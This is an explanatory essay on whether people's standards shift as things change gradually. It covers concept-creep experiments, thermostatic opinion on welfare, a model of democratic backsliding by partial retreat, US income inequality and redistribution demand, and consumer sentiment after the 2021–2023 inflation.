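Before New York introduced its congestion charge, the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* predicted that motorists there would view the charge somewhat more favourably once it began, however it affected their journeys. Researchers could test this by comparing drivers whose journeys got faster with drivers whose journeys did not. If approval rose equally in both groups, what drivers learned from their own journeys could not explain the rise.

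### Categories that change with frequency

People can also accept more of something because they have come to define it more narrowly. A resident might still want no more than 20 streets under surveillance, but no longer think of an ordinary camera as surveillance. They would tell a pollster that the amount of surveillance was "about right", even with cameras on more than 20 streets.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed that people's categories depend on how often they see examples. Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end throughout, while for others that share fell to 6% between the 200th and 350th dots. By the end, the second group's idea of blue had widened to include some dots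 they had earlier called not blue.

Students made the same shift even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become less common. Students told to be consistent also made it, whether or not they had the chance of a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent people. The bonus reduced the shift by about 30% in the statistical model, but instructions alone did not reduce it.

Levari and colleagues found the same widening in more complex judgements. In one study, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rare, the students judged more of the neutral faces threatening. In another, 84 students acted as an ethics committee and decided whether researchers could carry out proposed experiments. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as one to give people a plant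 that causes itching and tell them it is a remedy for itching. Levari and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, people working to reduce a social problem may fail to notice their success.

For a harmful practice that slowly spreads, the reverse case, in which examples become more common, matters more. Levari and colleagues tested it with the dots. When the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, the 22 students became less likely to call a given dot blue, so the category narrowed. The estimated effect was smaller than in the first study (8.1 against 12.5 in the same kind of model), but with about 20 students in each study, the difference could be due to chance.

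They did not run the reverse test with threatening faces or unethical proposals, which would be closer to politics. Other experiments give indirect evidence. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, people counted fewer symptoms as mental illness when symptoms were common than when they were rare, though the effects were small. In *Changes in the Prevalence of Thin Bodies Bias Young Women’s Judgments*, an online experiment with 419 young women, participants called more bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common. Because they had only two answers to choose from, the category "not overweight" narrowed as its examples became more common.

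The effect does not appear everywhere. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that people searching a scene for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of luggage, are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Searchers become stricter about what counts as a target, the opposite of what the students did with the dots. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, add that people's judgements of women's bodies shift with frequency but their judgements of men's bodies seem not to, which suggests that social expectations matter too.

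One explanation, according to Albrecht and Spektor, is Parducci's theory that people judge a thing by its rank among others they have seen and by how it compares with the extremes. Levari reported in 2022 that the widening shrank or disappeared when the range of the rare category expanded at the same time. If this also holds for surveillance, ordinary cameras would seem milder as the city installs more of them, because each would be one of many, and more intrusive devices such as face recognition would move the extreme further away.

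In one study, Levari and colleagues reduced the share of blue dots gradually for some students and all at once for others, and both groups changed what they counted as blue by about the same amount. The study had only 37 students, so it could have missed a modest difference. A sudden change gives people a chance to object first, but the result suggests that it can shift their categories as a slow change does, once they have seen enough new examples.

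### Why Americans' demand for welfare spending stayed flat

These experiments lasted from minutes to days, whereas the data on American opinion about welfare spending cover decades. Wlezien and Soroka point out that because relative preference (R) stayed roughly level while spending rose, something must have been raising the public's preferred level of spending (P*).

Wlezien and Soroka tried to explain the trend in support for welfare spending by looking at individual characteristics and the economy. Individual characteristics explained little of the change over time, which is some evidence against the idea that a generation raised with larger programmes had replaced an older one with lower expectations. Economic conditions mattered much more. Some raised support when the economy was doing well and others when it was doing badly, while income inequality held support down. Together these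 conditions could account for the trend.

Adaptation can also produce a flat line. If spending rises steadily and people's preferred level follows it, that level stays a fixed distance behind, as the baseline for weather did. For example, if spending rises by 2 units a year and people close half of the gap each year, R settles at −4 however far spending has risen. Simple habit would then look the same in a chart of R as Wlezien and Soroka's economic explanation.

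Whether people want more or less than they have can help show if they are only getting used to what exists. If they are, their preferred level can catch up with rising spending but cannot stay above it, so habit alone would leave the public permanently saying "too much". In the General Social Survey, the answer depends on the wording. Most people say that the country spends too little on "assistance to the poor", but far fewer say so about "welfare". Habit could explain a steady majority for less welfare, but not one for more help to the poor. Rising incomes could explain the latter, as Wlezien suspected for public spending in general. Growing need could also explain it, if people care about the help each poor person gets and the number of poor people grows.

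Evidence for the economic explanation is mixed as well. Barnes and Troeger (2015) describe research in which higher unemployment made Americans more liberal about policy in general and made British people keener on education spending but not health spending. They also cite a study of 40 years of American opinion in which recessions made little difference.

Researchers followed people through the recession that began in 2007. Margalit (2013) found that support for welfare spending fell over its first four years. This fits the economic explanation if people felt the country could afford less, but it also fits the thermostatic model, since spending on benefits rose sharply in those years. But people who lost their jobs became more supportive, so left-wing and right-wing voters grew more alike. The change faded soon after they found work. A few months of needing help did not permanently raise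 the level of help they wanted, though this is weak evidence about the effect of living with a large welfare programme for 30 years.

Statistics on a single country may not settle the question, because incomes and social spending rose together. The clearest test would be a lasting cut in spending while the economy kept growing. If growth raises the preferred level of spending, demand for more should increase every year after the cut. If people get used to what they have, demand should jump and then fade as the lower level becomes normal.

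## Small violations in sequence

Reasonable people disagree about welfare budgets and congestion charges, but most would call cheating or rigging an election wrong. Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether that standard holds, as might be expected, when the wrong grows in small steps.

### Pennies in a jar

In the best-known experiment, from *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), Gino and Bazerman showed 76 people 16 photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside. Participants either rejected the estimate or signed a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were correct for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round, passed the 10% limit in the fourth round and also reached $14 in the eleventh. The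 experimenters supplied the estimates, but participants could not tell whether they came from other participants.

The payments gave people a reason to overlook bad estimates. Participants earned 4% of every estimate they approved and nothing for one they rejected. The computer checked about one estimate in ten, and anyone who had approved one that was more than 10% out lost $5. Approving a $14 estimate that was this far out therefore earned 56 cents and cost an average of 50 cents in fines. Gino and Bazerman designed the payments to imitate the position of auditors, who have a financial reason to please the companies they check.

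Over the last six rounds, both groups saw the same $14 estimates. People who had seen the estimates rise gradually approved 52% of them, and people who had seen the sudden jump approved 24%. In the first of those rounds, the shares were 26% and 3%.

In a second study, 74 other people judged 12 estimates and then made four of their own, which earned money only if they were within 10% of the truth. Those who had seen the estimates rise gradually valued the jar at $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for the others. So some approvals in the gradual group may have been honest mistakes, because people could take the rising estimates as hints about the jar's value. But few people can have believed the jar held the full $14.

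Gino and Bazerman compared their result to slow change blindness, but Bazerman no longer stands by the result. In a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers, he says that he took part in a direct replication of one representative study, and that it did not confirm the original result. He also says that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the paper and that he never had access to the raw data. Gino has faced allegations of fraud in other research, which she denies. Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an academic scandal* describes Bazerman's 2025 book on the affair. These studies are no longer good evidence that people tolerate cheating more readily when it develops gradually, though one failed replication can't rule that out.

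Other experiments concern people's own misconduct. Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes four by David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues, in which getting away with minor infractions made it easier for people to justify bigger ones. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill* reports that people were more likely to act unethically when temptations grew gradually than when they suddenly faced a large one. If so, small violations could weaken the standards of the officials who commit them, whether or not they weaken the public's.

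### A leader who breaks a norm and then retreats

Voters may judge a leader less harshly for a violation if they feared a worse one. In *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* (2023), Grillo and Prato used this idea to explain how elected leaders can weaken democracy by loosening the limits on their own power, and gain support from people who value democracy.

Their model has one leader and a large number of citizens. Citizens differ in how much they like the leader's policies, but they all dislike violations of democratic norms, and only a minority like the policies enough to accept a violation for their sake. The leader wants popular support and also has policy views of his own, which citizens cannot observe. Events happen in this order:

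1. The leader respects democratic norms or challenges them, for example by attacking the powers of parliament.
2. Citizens see what he did and form an expectation of how far he will go.
3. A leader who has challenged the norms chooses how far to escalate, from a partial retreat to a full violation.
4. Citizens compare the outcome with what they expected and decide whether to support him.

Two equations describe a citizen's judgement:

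u = θ(1 + cd) − cd

v = u + η(u − r)

In the first equation, u is how good the outcome is for the citizen, θ is how much she likes the direction of the leader's policies, c is 1 if he challenged the norms and 0 otherwise, and d is how far he went. A challenge brings more of his policy but subtracts cd from every citizen's u for the damage to democracy. In the second equation, r is the outcome she expected after the leader's first move, η is the weight she puts on surprises, and v is her overall judgement. She supports the leader if v is zero or more. The idea of expectations as a reference point comes from Kőszegi and Rabin, but in Grillo and Prato's model the leader can lower the expectations before he has to meet them.

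For example, suppose a partial retreat does 0.3 units of damage, a full violation does 1 unit, and η is 1. Five in seven leaders who challenge a norm violate it fully, so citizens expect a challenge to do 0.8 units of damage on average. The table shows the judgement of a citizen who is neutral about the leader's policies (θ = 0).

| What the leader does | Outcome (u) | Expected outcome (r) | Surprise (u − r) | Judgement (v) |
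|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respects the norms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenges them, then partly retreats | −0.3 | −0.8 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Challenges them and goes all the way | −1 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 |

The partial retreat leaves democracy worse off than before, but citizens' relief outweighs the damage. If θ is spread evenly from −2 to 2, half of all citizens support a leader who respects the norms, 56% support one who challenges them and partly retreats, and 36% support one who carries the challenge through in full. The leader gains only because citizens dislike backsliding, since otherwise they would feel no fear after the challenge and no relief after the retreat.

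If citizens put no weight on surprises, any challenge would reduce support for the leader. Only leaders with extreme views would then challenge the norms, and they would always challenge them as much as possible.

### Doubt about the leader's aims

The strategy works only if voters are unsure what the leader wants. If the citizen in the example had known he would stop at 0.3, she would have expected 0.3, felt no relief and judged him at −0.3. The retreat pleases her because other leaders who started the same way did not stop. Grillo and Prato show that more leaders challenge norms and then retreat as uncertainty grows. If the uncertainty is large enough and voters put enough weight on surprises, even some leaders who would rather respect the norms challenge them and then retreat.

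Strong parties and independent news media reduce uncertainty about a leader's plans, because voters can infer them from the party's programme and from reporting. Grillo and Prato therefore expect the strategy to be most common among leaders who depart from their party's traditional platform and rely on personal appeal. One of their examples is Matteo Salvini, who turned an Italian regional party into a nationalist movement built around himself.

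Political scientists usually expect polarization to increase backsliding, because voters who strongly dislike the other side will forgive more from their own. Grillo and Prato predict that when voters care about surprises and are unsure of the leader, polarization makes mild violations rarer and severe ones more common. Polarized voters respond less to anything the leader does, so he loses less by committing severe violations but also gains less by retreating. In a preliminary check on 16 democracies from 2009 to 2019, more polarized countries did seem to have fewer small declines in an index of liberal democracy and more large ones. Sixteen countries are too few to confirm the prediction, and they could differ in many other ways.

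In the model, courts and parliaments that can limit the damage make violations less severe. But they may also encourage more leaders to attempt violations, because a challenge that a court will mostly undo does little harm and still produces relief.

### Did real leaders gain from retreating?

The model predicts that a leader's popularity will fall after the challenge and then recover after the retreat, perhaps to above its earlier level. One of several examples Grillo and Prato give is the British prime minister Boris Johnson, who in August 2019 obtained a five-week suspension of parliament shortly before a Brexit deadline. In polls, 46% opposed the suspension and 30% supported it. His net approval (approval minus disapproval) fell from −7 in late July to −18 in mid-September. The Supreme Court ruled the suspension unlawful later that month, Johnson accepted the ruling, and by the end of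 October his net approval was +2.

But Johnson also reached a new Brexit deal with the European Union in October, which could explain much of the recovery. In Poland, support for the governing Law and Justice party fell from about 40% to 35% in 2016, as a bill to ban all elective abortions moved through parliament. The party abandoned the bill after mass protests, and support rose to 38%. These cases fit the predicted fall and recovery, but Grillo and Prato chose them as illustrations, and the polls do not show whether relief caused the recoveries.

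The retreats count against one rival explanation, that each violation dulls people's reaction to the next, because leaders relying on that would have little reason to back down. Grillo and Prato also consider whether leaders are testing how much the public will accept. This could explain the retreats, but a leader who retreats after a failed test should be much less popular, and Johnson was not.

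### Starting small or starting large

A leader could also begin with minor violations and work up to serious ones. Caterina Chiopris, Monika Nalepa and Georg Vanberg compare such a leader to a wolf in sheep's clothing. Mild early steps keep citizens from recognising his intentions, and by the time they do, it may be too late to remove him. This leader tries not to alarm people, whereas Grillo and Prato's leader frightens them early so that his later behaviour will look moderate.

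Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, compared the two orders in an experiment with 4,234 American adults. Participants read about an imaginary governor who belonged to their own party and shared their policy views. Independents got a governor from a randomly chosen party. In the story, the governor took six actions, three months apart. After each one, participants said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election.

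An earlier survey had asked 1,568 people how harmful various actions would be to democracy, and Yeung selected six of those actions. The mildest barred election officials from accepting money from non-profit organisations that help to run elections. The most severe was a proposal to abolish the bipartisan election commission to give the governor's party more control over elections. One group read the six from mildest to most severe, another from most severe to mildest, and a third in a mixed order. A fourth group read about a governor who did controversial but democratic things, such as vetoing a bill.

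Participants turned against the governor soonest when the worst violation came first. After one action, 52% of that group had voted for removal, compared with 30% of those who saw the mildest violation first. After two actions, the shares were 68% and 46%. At any step, people who had not yet voted for removal were about 32% more likely to do so if the violations were getting milder than if they were getting worse.

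By the sixth action, the three groups that read about violations had converged, with 18% to 19% of participants in each never having voted for removal. The order therefore affected when people reacted but hardly affected how many eventually did. Delay could still matter a great deal in politics, because a leader can use the extra time to weaken the elections that might remove him. The experiment did not include this effect, since the governor's early actions never weakened the recall vote.

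Yeung had predicted that steadily worsening violations would be the most successful strategy, but participants reacted about as quickly to the mixed order, which began with a moderately severe action. The results therefore don't show that a steady build-up lulls people. A simpler explanation is that people add up what a leader has done and turn against him when the total passes some limit, which happens sooner if the worst comes first. Yeung also suggests that a severe first act affects how people see everything that follows.

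Yeung did not design the experiment to test any particular formal model, and its results do not refute Grillo and Prato's. In their model, the leader partly withdraws a threat, but the governor in the experiment who started with the worst violation withdrew nothing and went on to commit five more. Yeung's main measure was also the first vote for removal, so it could not detect people who condemned the governor at first and later felt relieved.

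How often participants voted to remove the governor is less informative than the differences between the groups. Even when the governor did nothing undemocratic, 60% of participants voted for removal at some point, although the governor shared their policy views. Voting against an imaginary politician has no real consequences, and supporters of a real one may be more loyal. The experiment also told participants plainly about each violation, whereas a leader who starts small would try to make violations less obvious.

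### When nobody plans the change

Many slow changes have no leader behind them. A city could end up with cameras on 40 streets because the police, the transport department and the parks department each installed a few, without anyone planning the total. Residents would experience neither an early shock that lowered their expectations nor a later retreat that relieved them. Their standards could still slip through habit or forgetting, but Grillo and Prato's model would not explain that change.

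Unplanned events can also cause fear and then relief, and officials can benefit from the relief. Suppose a city puts cameras on 60 streets after a terrorist attack and cuts the number to 40 a year later. Residents who wanted only 20 before the attack may welcome the cut because they expected all 60 to stay. An AI company that drops a plan to abolish one of its safety rules and weakens the rule instead might meet less criticism for the same reason.

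An unplanned change also gives people less to react to. Yeung suggests that part of the anger at a leader's first violation may be about what it reveals of his plans. When three departments add cameras separately, there is no hidden plan to discover and no single official to vote out, so residents can object only to the total. Yeung's participants could easily keep a running total because they read all six actions in one survey, but residents would have to add up ten years of small installations by several departments.

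## Rising income inequality in the United States

The gap between American incomes widened over four decades through millions of separate pay deals, business decisions and changes to tax law, without anyone deciding how wide it should be. A standard economic theory predicts that Americans would respond by demanding more redistribution, meaning taxes and benefits that move income from richer people to poorer ones, but pollsters have found little increase in that demand. One possible explanation is that Americans' idea of a fair gap widened along with the actual one, though there are several others.

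### How much the gap has grown

*The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026), by the Congressional Budget Office, reports that the richest 1% of households received 9% of all income before federal taxes and means-tested benefits in 1979 and 18% in 2022. After those taxes and benefits, their share rose from 7% to 14%, while the share of the middle three-fifths of households fell by six percentage points. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if all households have the same income and 1 if one household has everything. According to *Snapshots of the US Income Distribution* (2026), on the economics blog Conversable Economist, the American figure after taxes and transfers was 0.434 in 2022, while the advanced economies of Europe are closer to 0.3.

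Seven points in 43 years is about a sixth of a point a year, and yearly swings can hide it. Inequality fell in 2022, for example, because profits from selling shares and other assets fell from the previous year's record high. Equitable Growth (2026), a research organisation, reports that the income of the poorest fifth of households rose by 1.5% after inflation in 2025, compared with 2.1% overall. No household could detect that difference in its own budget, but if it continued for 40 years, overall income would rise about 27% relative to the income of the poorest fifth.

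Economists disagree about how much of the rise remains after taxes and transfers. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman produced the best-known estimates of a large increase. Auten and Splinter (2024) use the same tax data in *Income Inequality in the United States* and find a much smaller increase. The table combines their results with the official ones and figures from the Tax Policy Center's *Measuring Income Inequality*.

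| Estimate | Income measured | Years | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | Before transfers and taxes | 1979–2022 | 9% to 18% |
| Congressional Budget Office | After transfers and taxes | 1979–2022 | 7% to 14% |
| Auten and Splinter | Before taxes | 1979–2019 | 9% to 14% |
| Auten and Splinter | After transfers and taxes | 1960–2019 | 8% to 9% |
| Piketty, Saez and Zucman | After transfers and taxes | 1960–2019 | 9% to 15% |

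Only about 60% of national income appears on tax returns, so both teams have to estimate who received the rest. They disagree most about unreported business income. For 2014, Auten and Splinter put the pretax share of the top 1% six points below the other team's estimate, and unreported business income accounts for two of those points. Auten and Splinter also correct for falling marriage rates among people with low and middle incomes, who therefore file more separate tax returns. This raises the total number of returns, so the top 1% of returns includes more well-off people than before.

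Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2024) replied in a comment, also called *Income Inequality in the United States*, that Auten and Splinter had assigned some of the missing income to the wrong people. Tax law lets business partnerships write off their investments faster than the assets wear out, so much of their income goes untaxed. Auten and Splinter assigned $343 billion of this income in 2019 to people who run businesses alone, such as farmers and Uber drivers. The top 1% earn 80% of taxable partnership income but only 15% of taxable income from one-person businesses. Piketty and colleagues calculate that this mistake and a similar one lower the top 1%'s share of income in 2019 by nearly two percentage points. After also changing how tax evasion and untaxed investment income are treated, they get figures similar to their own. The July version of their comment called the partnership problem an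 error, and the September version called it "an empirical issue."

All the estimates show that the gap in pretax income grew. The Congressional Budget Office's estimates of after-tax income are closer to those of Piketty and colleagues, since they show that the top share doubled. But its measure is slightly different, because it leaves out state and local taxes. Auten and Splinter deduct those taxes and also add a share of government spending on public services to people's incomes. If Auten and Splinter are right, Americans had a much smaller rise in inequality to react to.

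### Why demand for redistribution should have risen

The economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard set out the standard prediction in 1981, in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*. People with below-average incomes gain from redistribution, and they gain more as the rich pull further ahead. In a simplified version of the model, the government taxes everyone at the same rate t and shares the revenue equally. A voter with income y, in a country where the average income is m, then ends up with:

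(1 − t)y + (t − t²/2)m

The first part is what the voter keeps after tax, and the second is the equal payment. The term t²/2 stands for revenue that the government loses because people work less when taxes are high. The voter does best when the tax rate is:

t = 1 − y/m

If everyone votes, the winning tax rate is the one the median voter wants. Suppose she earns $80,000, and a few very high incomes pull the average up to $100,000. She wants a rate of 20%. If the rich get richer and the average rises to $115,000 while her income stays the same, she wants a rate of about 30%.

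This formula does not include the voter's past. She would want 30% whether the average had risen over one year or over 40, even if she did not know what it used to be. But the model assumes that she knows roughly how her income compares with the average, believes that the government will pay out what it collects, and judges policies by what they do for her own income. If demand for redistribution did not rise with inequality, at least one of these assumptions is probably wrong.

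### What Americans told pollsters

Since 1978 the General Social Survey has asked whether the government should reduce income differences between rich and poor. In *Support for Redistribution in an Age of Rising Inequality*, Ashok, Kuziemko and Washington (2015) found that Americans' support for redistribution had not increased since the 1970s. It had fallen most among older people and Black Americans.

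Gallup's polls suggest that public support for redistribution has risen slightly at most. In 1984, 60% of Americans said that money and wealth should be more evenly distributed, and in 2015, 63% did. The share who wanted the government to redistribute wealth by "heavy taxes on the rich" rose from 45% in 1998 to 52% in 2013, and was still 52% in 2022. Opinion on existing taxes moved the other way. In 1992, 77% said that people with high incomes paid too little federal tax. Congress raised the top rate from 31% to 39.6% the following year, and during the 2010s the share was around 60%. The thermostatic model predicts a fall after a tax rise, but the share did not return to 77% after the tax cuts of the 2000s.

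The political scientist Larry Bartels thinks income inequality has had "remarkably little traction" as an issue. Bartels (2023) argues that even the rise of Bernie Sanders, a self-described socialist and serious presidential candidate in 2016, had little effect on public opinion about specific policies.

But redistribution was growing, so a flat trend in these answers does not mean that the amount people wanted stayed the same. For the poorest fifth of households, public health insurance through Medicaid and a related programme for children was worth 9% of their other income in 1979 and 48% in 2022, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Refundable tax credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no income tax, rose from 1% to 12%. Taxes and transfers reduced inequality more in 2022 than in most years since 1979.

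As with welfare spending, the amount of redistribution that people wanted probably rose along with the amount they got. This could be the rise in demand that Meltzer and Richard predicted, which the government partly met, or it could be habit. Getting used to large programmes would raise demand for redistribution, though getting used to wide income gaps would lower it. People may also not have noticed some of the growth, because part of the rise in Medicaid spending reflects the higher cost of medical care, and families on Medicaid never see the money.

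### Coming to see wider gaps as fair

The most direct evidence that standards move comes from experiments by Kris-Stella Trump (2017), reported in *Income Inequality Influences Perceptions of Legitimate Income Differences*. She found that people who believed income differences were larger also thought larger differences were legitimate. In three experiments, people's views of which differences were fair shifted in response to either their own experience of inequality or information about inequality in their country. One experiment took place in Sweden, so the effect may not be limited to Americans. She concludes that the public reacts to inequality by adapting its expectations rather than demanding more redistribution.

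People can come to accept a larger pay gap as fair and still have reason to object to the actual one. For example, someone might believe that managers earn 5 times as much as their workers and think that 3 times would be fair. If she then learns that they earn 15 times as much, and now thinks that 6 times would be fair, her standard has doubled, but the difference between the actual and fair ratios has grown from 2 to 9. Her demand for a smaller gap would stay the same only if her idea of a fair ratio rose as much as her belief about the actual one. The experiments support the claim that people's standards shift, but they do not show that they shift that far over the years.

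In a fourth experiment, Trump found that people's views of fair income differences shift with actual inequality partly because of a psychological need to see their society as fair, as system justification theory proposes. *Does Inequality Beget Inequality?* (Trump and White, 2018) found that information about inequality did not strengthen this need, a change that would have led people to defend the system more as it became less equal. People may also favour what already exists (status quo bias) or treat current salaries as a hint about what each job is worth.

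Kelly and Enns (2010), in *Inequality and the Dynamics of Public Opinion*, used answers to hundreds of survey questions from 1952 to 2006 to track how much Americans wanted the government to do. They found that opinion moved to the right when inequality rose. In *UT professor finds economic inequality is self-reinforcing* (2010), Kelly said that this was true of both rich and poor. If so, inequality would reinforce itself, because voters would want less of the policies that reduce it.

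Adaptation alone could not make demand for redistribution fall. If people fully accepted each increase in inequality, their demand would stay the same. For it to fall, the income gap they consider fair would have to grow faster than the actual gap, or something else would have to move opinion to the right. Many things changed in the United States between 1952 and 2006, and a study of one country's yearly averages cannot easily separate their effects.

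The result has also not held up well. Johnston and Newman (2016), in *Economic Inequality and U.S. Public Policy Mood Across Space and Time*, corrected what they saw as mistakes in the statistical model and found that the conclusion no longer held. Kelly later became more cautious. In the Niskanen Center's *Why Rising Inequality Doesn't Stimulate Political Action*, he says that the public does not respond to rising inequality very consistently in either direction, except that poor people seem to become less supportive of redistribution. Even a lack of response counts against Meltzer and Richard's model, but adaptation and ignorance would explain it equally well.

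### People who misjudge the gap

Gimpelson and Treisman (2018), in *Misperceiving Inequality*, argue that most people do not know how unequal their country is, whether inequality is rising, or where they fall in the income distribution. They compared several large international surveys with economic data and found widespread mistakes whichever measures they used. Demand for redistribution was strongly related to perceived inequality but not to actual inequality.

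In the Meltzer and Richard model, a voter with 80% of the average income wants a 20% tax rate. If she wrongly believes she has 95%, she wants only a 5% rate, and she may not change her mind as the rich pull ahead. Evidence from Argentina suggests that such mistakes affect support for redistribution. Cruces, Perez-Truglia and Tetaz (2013) surveyed households in Buenos Aires and told some of them their true position in the income distribution. Those who had overestimated their position then favored more redistribution.

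Americans also greatly underestimate pay at the top. Kiatpongsan and Norton (2014), in *How Much (More) Should CEOs Make?*, report that on average Americans thought the heads of large companies earned about 30 times as much as unskilled workers, and that about 7 times would be ideal. The actual figure was about 350. People who have not noticed most of a change cannot have got used to it the way Americans got used to unusual weather, which they experienced themselves. They may still have got used to the pay gap they think exists, but they would like even that to be much smaller.

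Ignorance of rising inequality does not seem to fully explain why Americans have not demanded more redistribution. *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues, 2015) reports online experiments with about 4,000 Americans. Some participants used an interactive page that showed where their household stood in the income distribution and what it would have earned if growth since 1980 had been evenly shared. The information made them much more concerned about inequality but hardly changed the taxes and benefits they wanted.

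The estate tax, a tax on large inheritances, was an exception. Support for raising it doubled when participants learned how few people pay it. One explanation is that participants saw how this tax related to inequality but may have doubted that other policies would help. Distrust of government seems to contribute to that doubt. When Kuziemko and colleagues prompted people to think about their reasons for distrusting the government, support for programmes to reduce poverty fell. People can therefore object to inequality and still oppose giving the government more money.

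### Objecting to inequality but preferring other remedies

Survey questions about redistribution miss some people who want to reduce inequality in other ways. In *Americans' Social Policy Preferences in the Era of Rising Inequality*, McCall and Kenworthy (2009) found that Americans in the 1980s and 1990s objected to inequality and increasingly believed that the government should address it, but favoured more spending on education rather than traditional programmes that transfer income. McCall and Kenworthy suggest that people may be unsure how to reduce inequality and so take their cues from whatever politicians are debating.

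In *The Undeserving Rich*, McCall argues that Americans worry most about inequality when the economy grows but only the rich seem to benefit, while good jobs, fair pay and good schools are hard for everyone else to get. They then want more opportunities and higher pay for ordinary workers, so that the market produces a smaller gap. Someone who wants higher wages may tell a pollster that she opposes more welfare, and a researcher who looks only at that answer would wrongly conclude that she has accepted inequality.

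Her account also suggests why concern about inequality would not rise in step with the top 1%'s share of income. If people react to lost opportunities, they may worry less during a boom that benefits most workers, even if the rich gain more. On a chart comparing the two, this would look like adaptation, although people's standards had not changed.

### How much adaptation explains

Americans have not fully adapted to inequality. Most have told Gallup that wealth should be more evenly distributed, and the pay gap that people call ideal is about a quarter of the gap they believe exists. But their idea of a fair gap may have followed the actual gap with a delay, as the baseline for weather did, which would explain why the share who want wealth more evenly distributed has stayed near 60%. It could equally have stayed there because people did not know that inequality was rising.

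The experiments by Kuziemko and colleagues help to separate these possibilities, because information about growth since 1980 restored a comparison that many participants had probably lost. If a shifted baseline had been the main obstacle, participants who saw this information should have demanded more redistribution. They became more concerned, which suggests that ignorance or a shifted baseline had been limiting their concern, but most of the expected demand for redistribution did not appear. Distrust, doubts about the available policies and a preference for other remedies can explain this better than adaptation can. However, the experiment lasted minutes, and people might need longer to connect a new fact to a policy.

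Age is further evidence against a large role for shifting baselines. Older Americans had lived through the more equal 1960s and 1970s, so they should judge inequality by the strictest standard and object most, as older fishers did when fish stocks fell. Yet older people turned against redistribution more than most. Ashok and colleagues found that much of this shift was associated with growing opposition to government health insurance, perhaps because older people feared that wider coverage would come at the expense of Medicare, the public health programme for the elderly. Such self-interest could outweigh a clear memory of a more equal country, so the age pattern does not prove that older people had forgotten it.

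Adaptation probably explains a modest part of the muted response. Kris-Stella Trump's experiments are good evidence that people's standards can move, but nobody has measured how far they moved over these 40 years. Data from the International Social Survey Programme could supply an estimate, because Americans have reported at intervals since 1987 what they think people in various jobs earn and ought to earn. If their views of what people ought to earn have risen as fast as their estimates of actual pay, adaptation deserves more weight. How much there is to explain also depends on which income estimates are right. On Piketty and colleagues' estimates, voters accepted a large rise in after-tax inequality without asking for much more redistribution. On Auten and Splinter's, taxes and transfers cancelled most of the increase, so the flat trend in demand for redistribution needs much less explaining.

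## Prices after the 2021 to 2023 inflation

Americans badly underestimated the pay gap and rarely asked the government to narrow it, but they noticed higher prices at once. Prices jumped in 2021 and 2022, and Americans were still gloomy about the economy at the end of 2026, more than four years after inflation peaked. Morris and Nir (2026), in *It'll be years before Americans get used to higher prices*, argue that voters punished the Democrats for high prices in 2024 and have punished the Republicans since. Hungarian job seekers seemed to get used to lower benefits within months, but Americans' anger about prices has lasted for years, which suggests that people don't adapt to every loss that quickly.

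### Inflation and the price level

Inflation is the rate at which prices rise, and the price level is what things cost. When inflation falls, prices usually keep rising, but more slowly. Suppose people are used to inflation of 2% a year and a basket of groceries costs $100. Prices then rise by 8% a year for two years before inflation returns to 2%.

| Year | Inflation | Cost of the basket | Extra cost compared with steady 2% inflation | Extra inflation people still feel if half of it fades each year |
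|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | $108 | $6 | 6 points |
| 2 | 8% | $117 | $13 | 9 points |
| 3 | 2% | $119 | $13 | 4.5 points |
| 4 | 2% | $121 | $13 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 2% | $124 | $13 | 1.1 points |

A shopper who judges by the inflation rate stops complaining in year 3. A shopper who compares her bill with the earlier price trend still finds it $13 too high in year 5, and will always find it too high. In the last column, the shopper's standard catches up with prices, so the surge hardly bothers her by year 5.

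The consumer price index of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) rose 29%, from 261.6 in January 2021 to 337.5 in October 2026. At 2% a year it would have risen 12%. Prices were therefore about 15% higher than they would have been at that rate, the same gap Morris and Nir calculated in the spring.

Inflation itself fell much sooner. Jill on Money's *Are We Getting Used to High Prices?* gives its peak as 9.1% in June 2022. The White House's *December 2023 CPI Report* (2024) put it at 6.5% in December 2022 and 3.4% a year later. By February 2026 it was 2.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026).

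### Consumer sentiment since 2022

The University of Michigan's sentiment index is the best-known measure of how Americans feel about the economy. Ryan Cummings, Ben Harris and Neale Mahoney describe it in Brookings' *The paradox between the macroeconomy and household sentiment*. Each month the university asks 900 to 1,000 people five questions about their own finances and the economy. The index is roughly the share who feel good minus the share who feel bad, plus 100. None of the questions mentions prices, and the one about a family's present finances asks how they compare with a year ago.

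| Month | Inflation over the previous year | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 9.1% | 50.0 |
| December 2024 | 2.9% | 74.0 |
| November 2025 | 2.7% | 51.0 |
| February 2026 | 2.4% | 56.6 |
| May 2026 | 4.2% | 44.8 |
| October 2026 | No figure (3.7% in September) | 48.0 |
| December 2026 | No figure yet | 55.7 (preliminary) |

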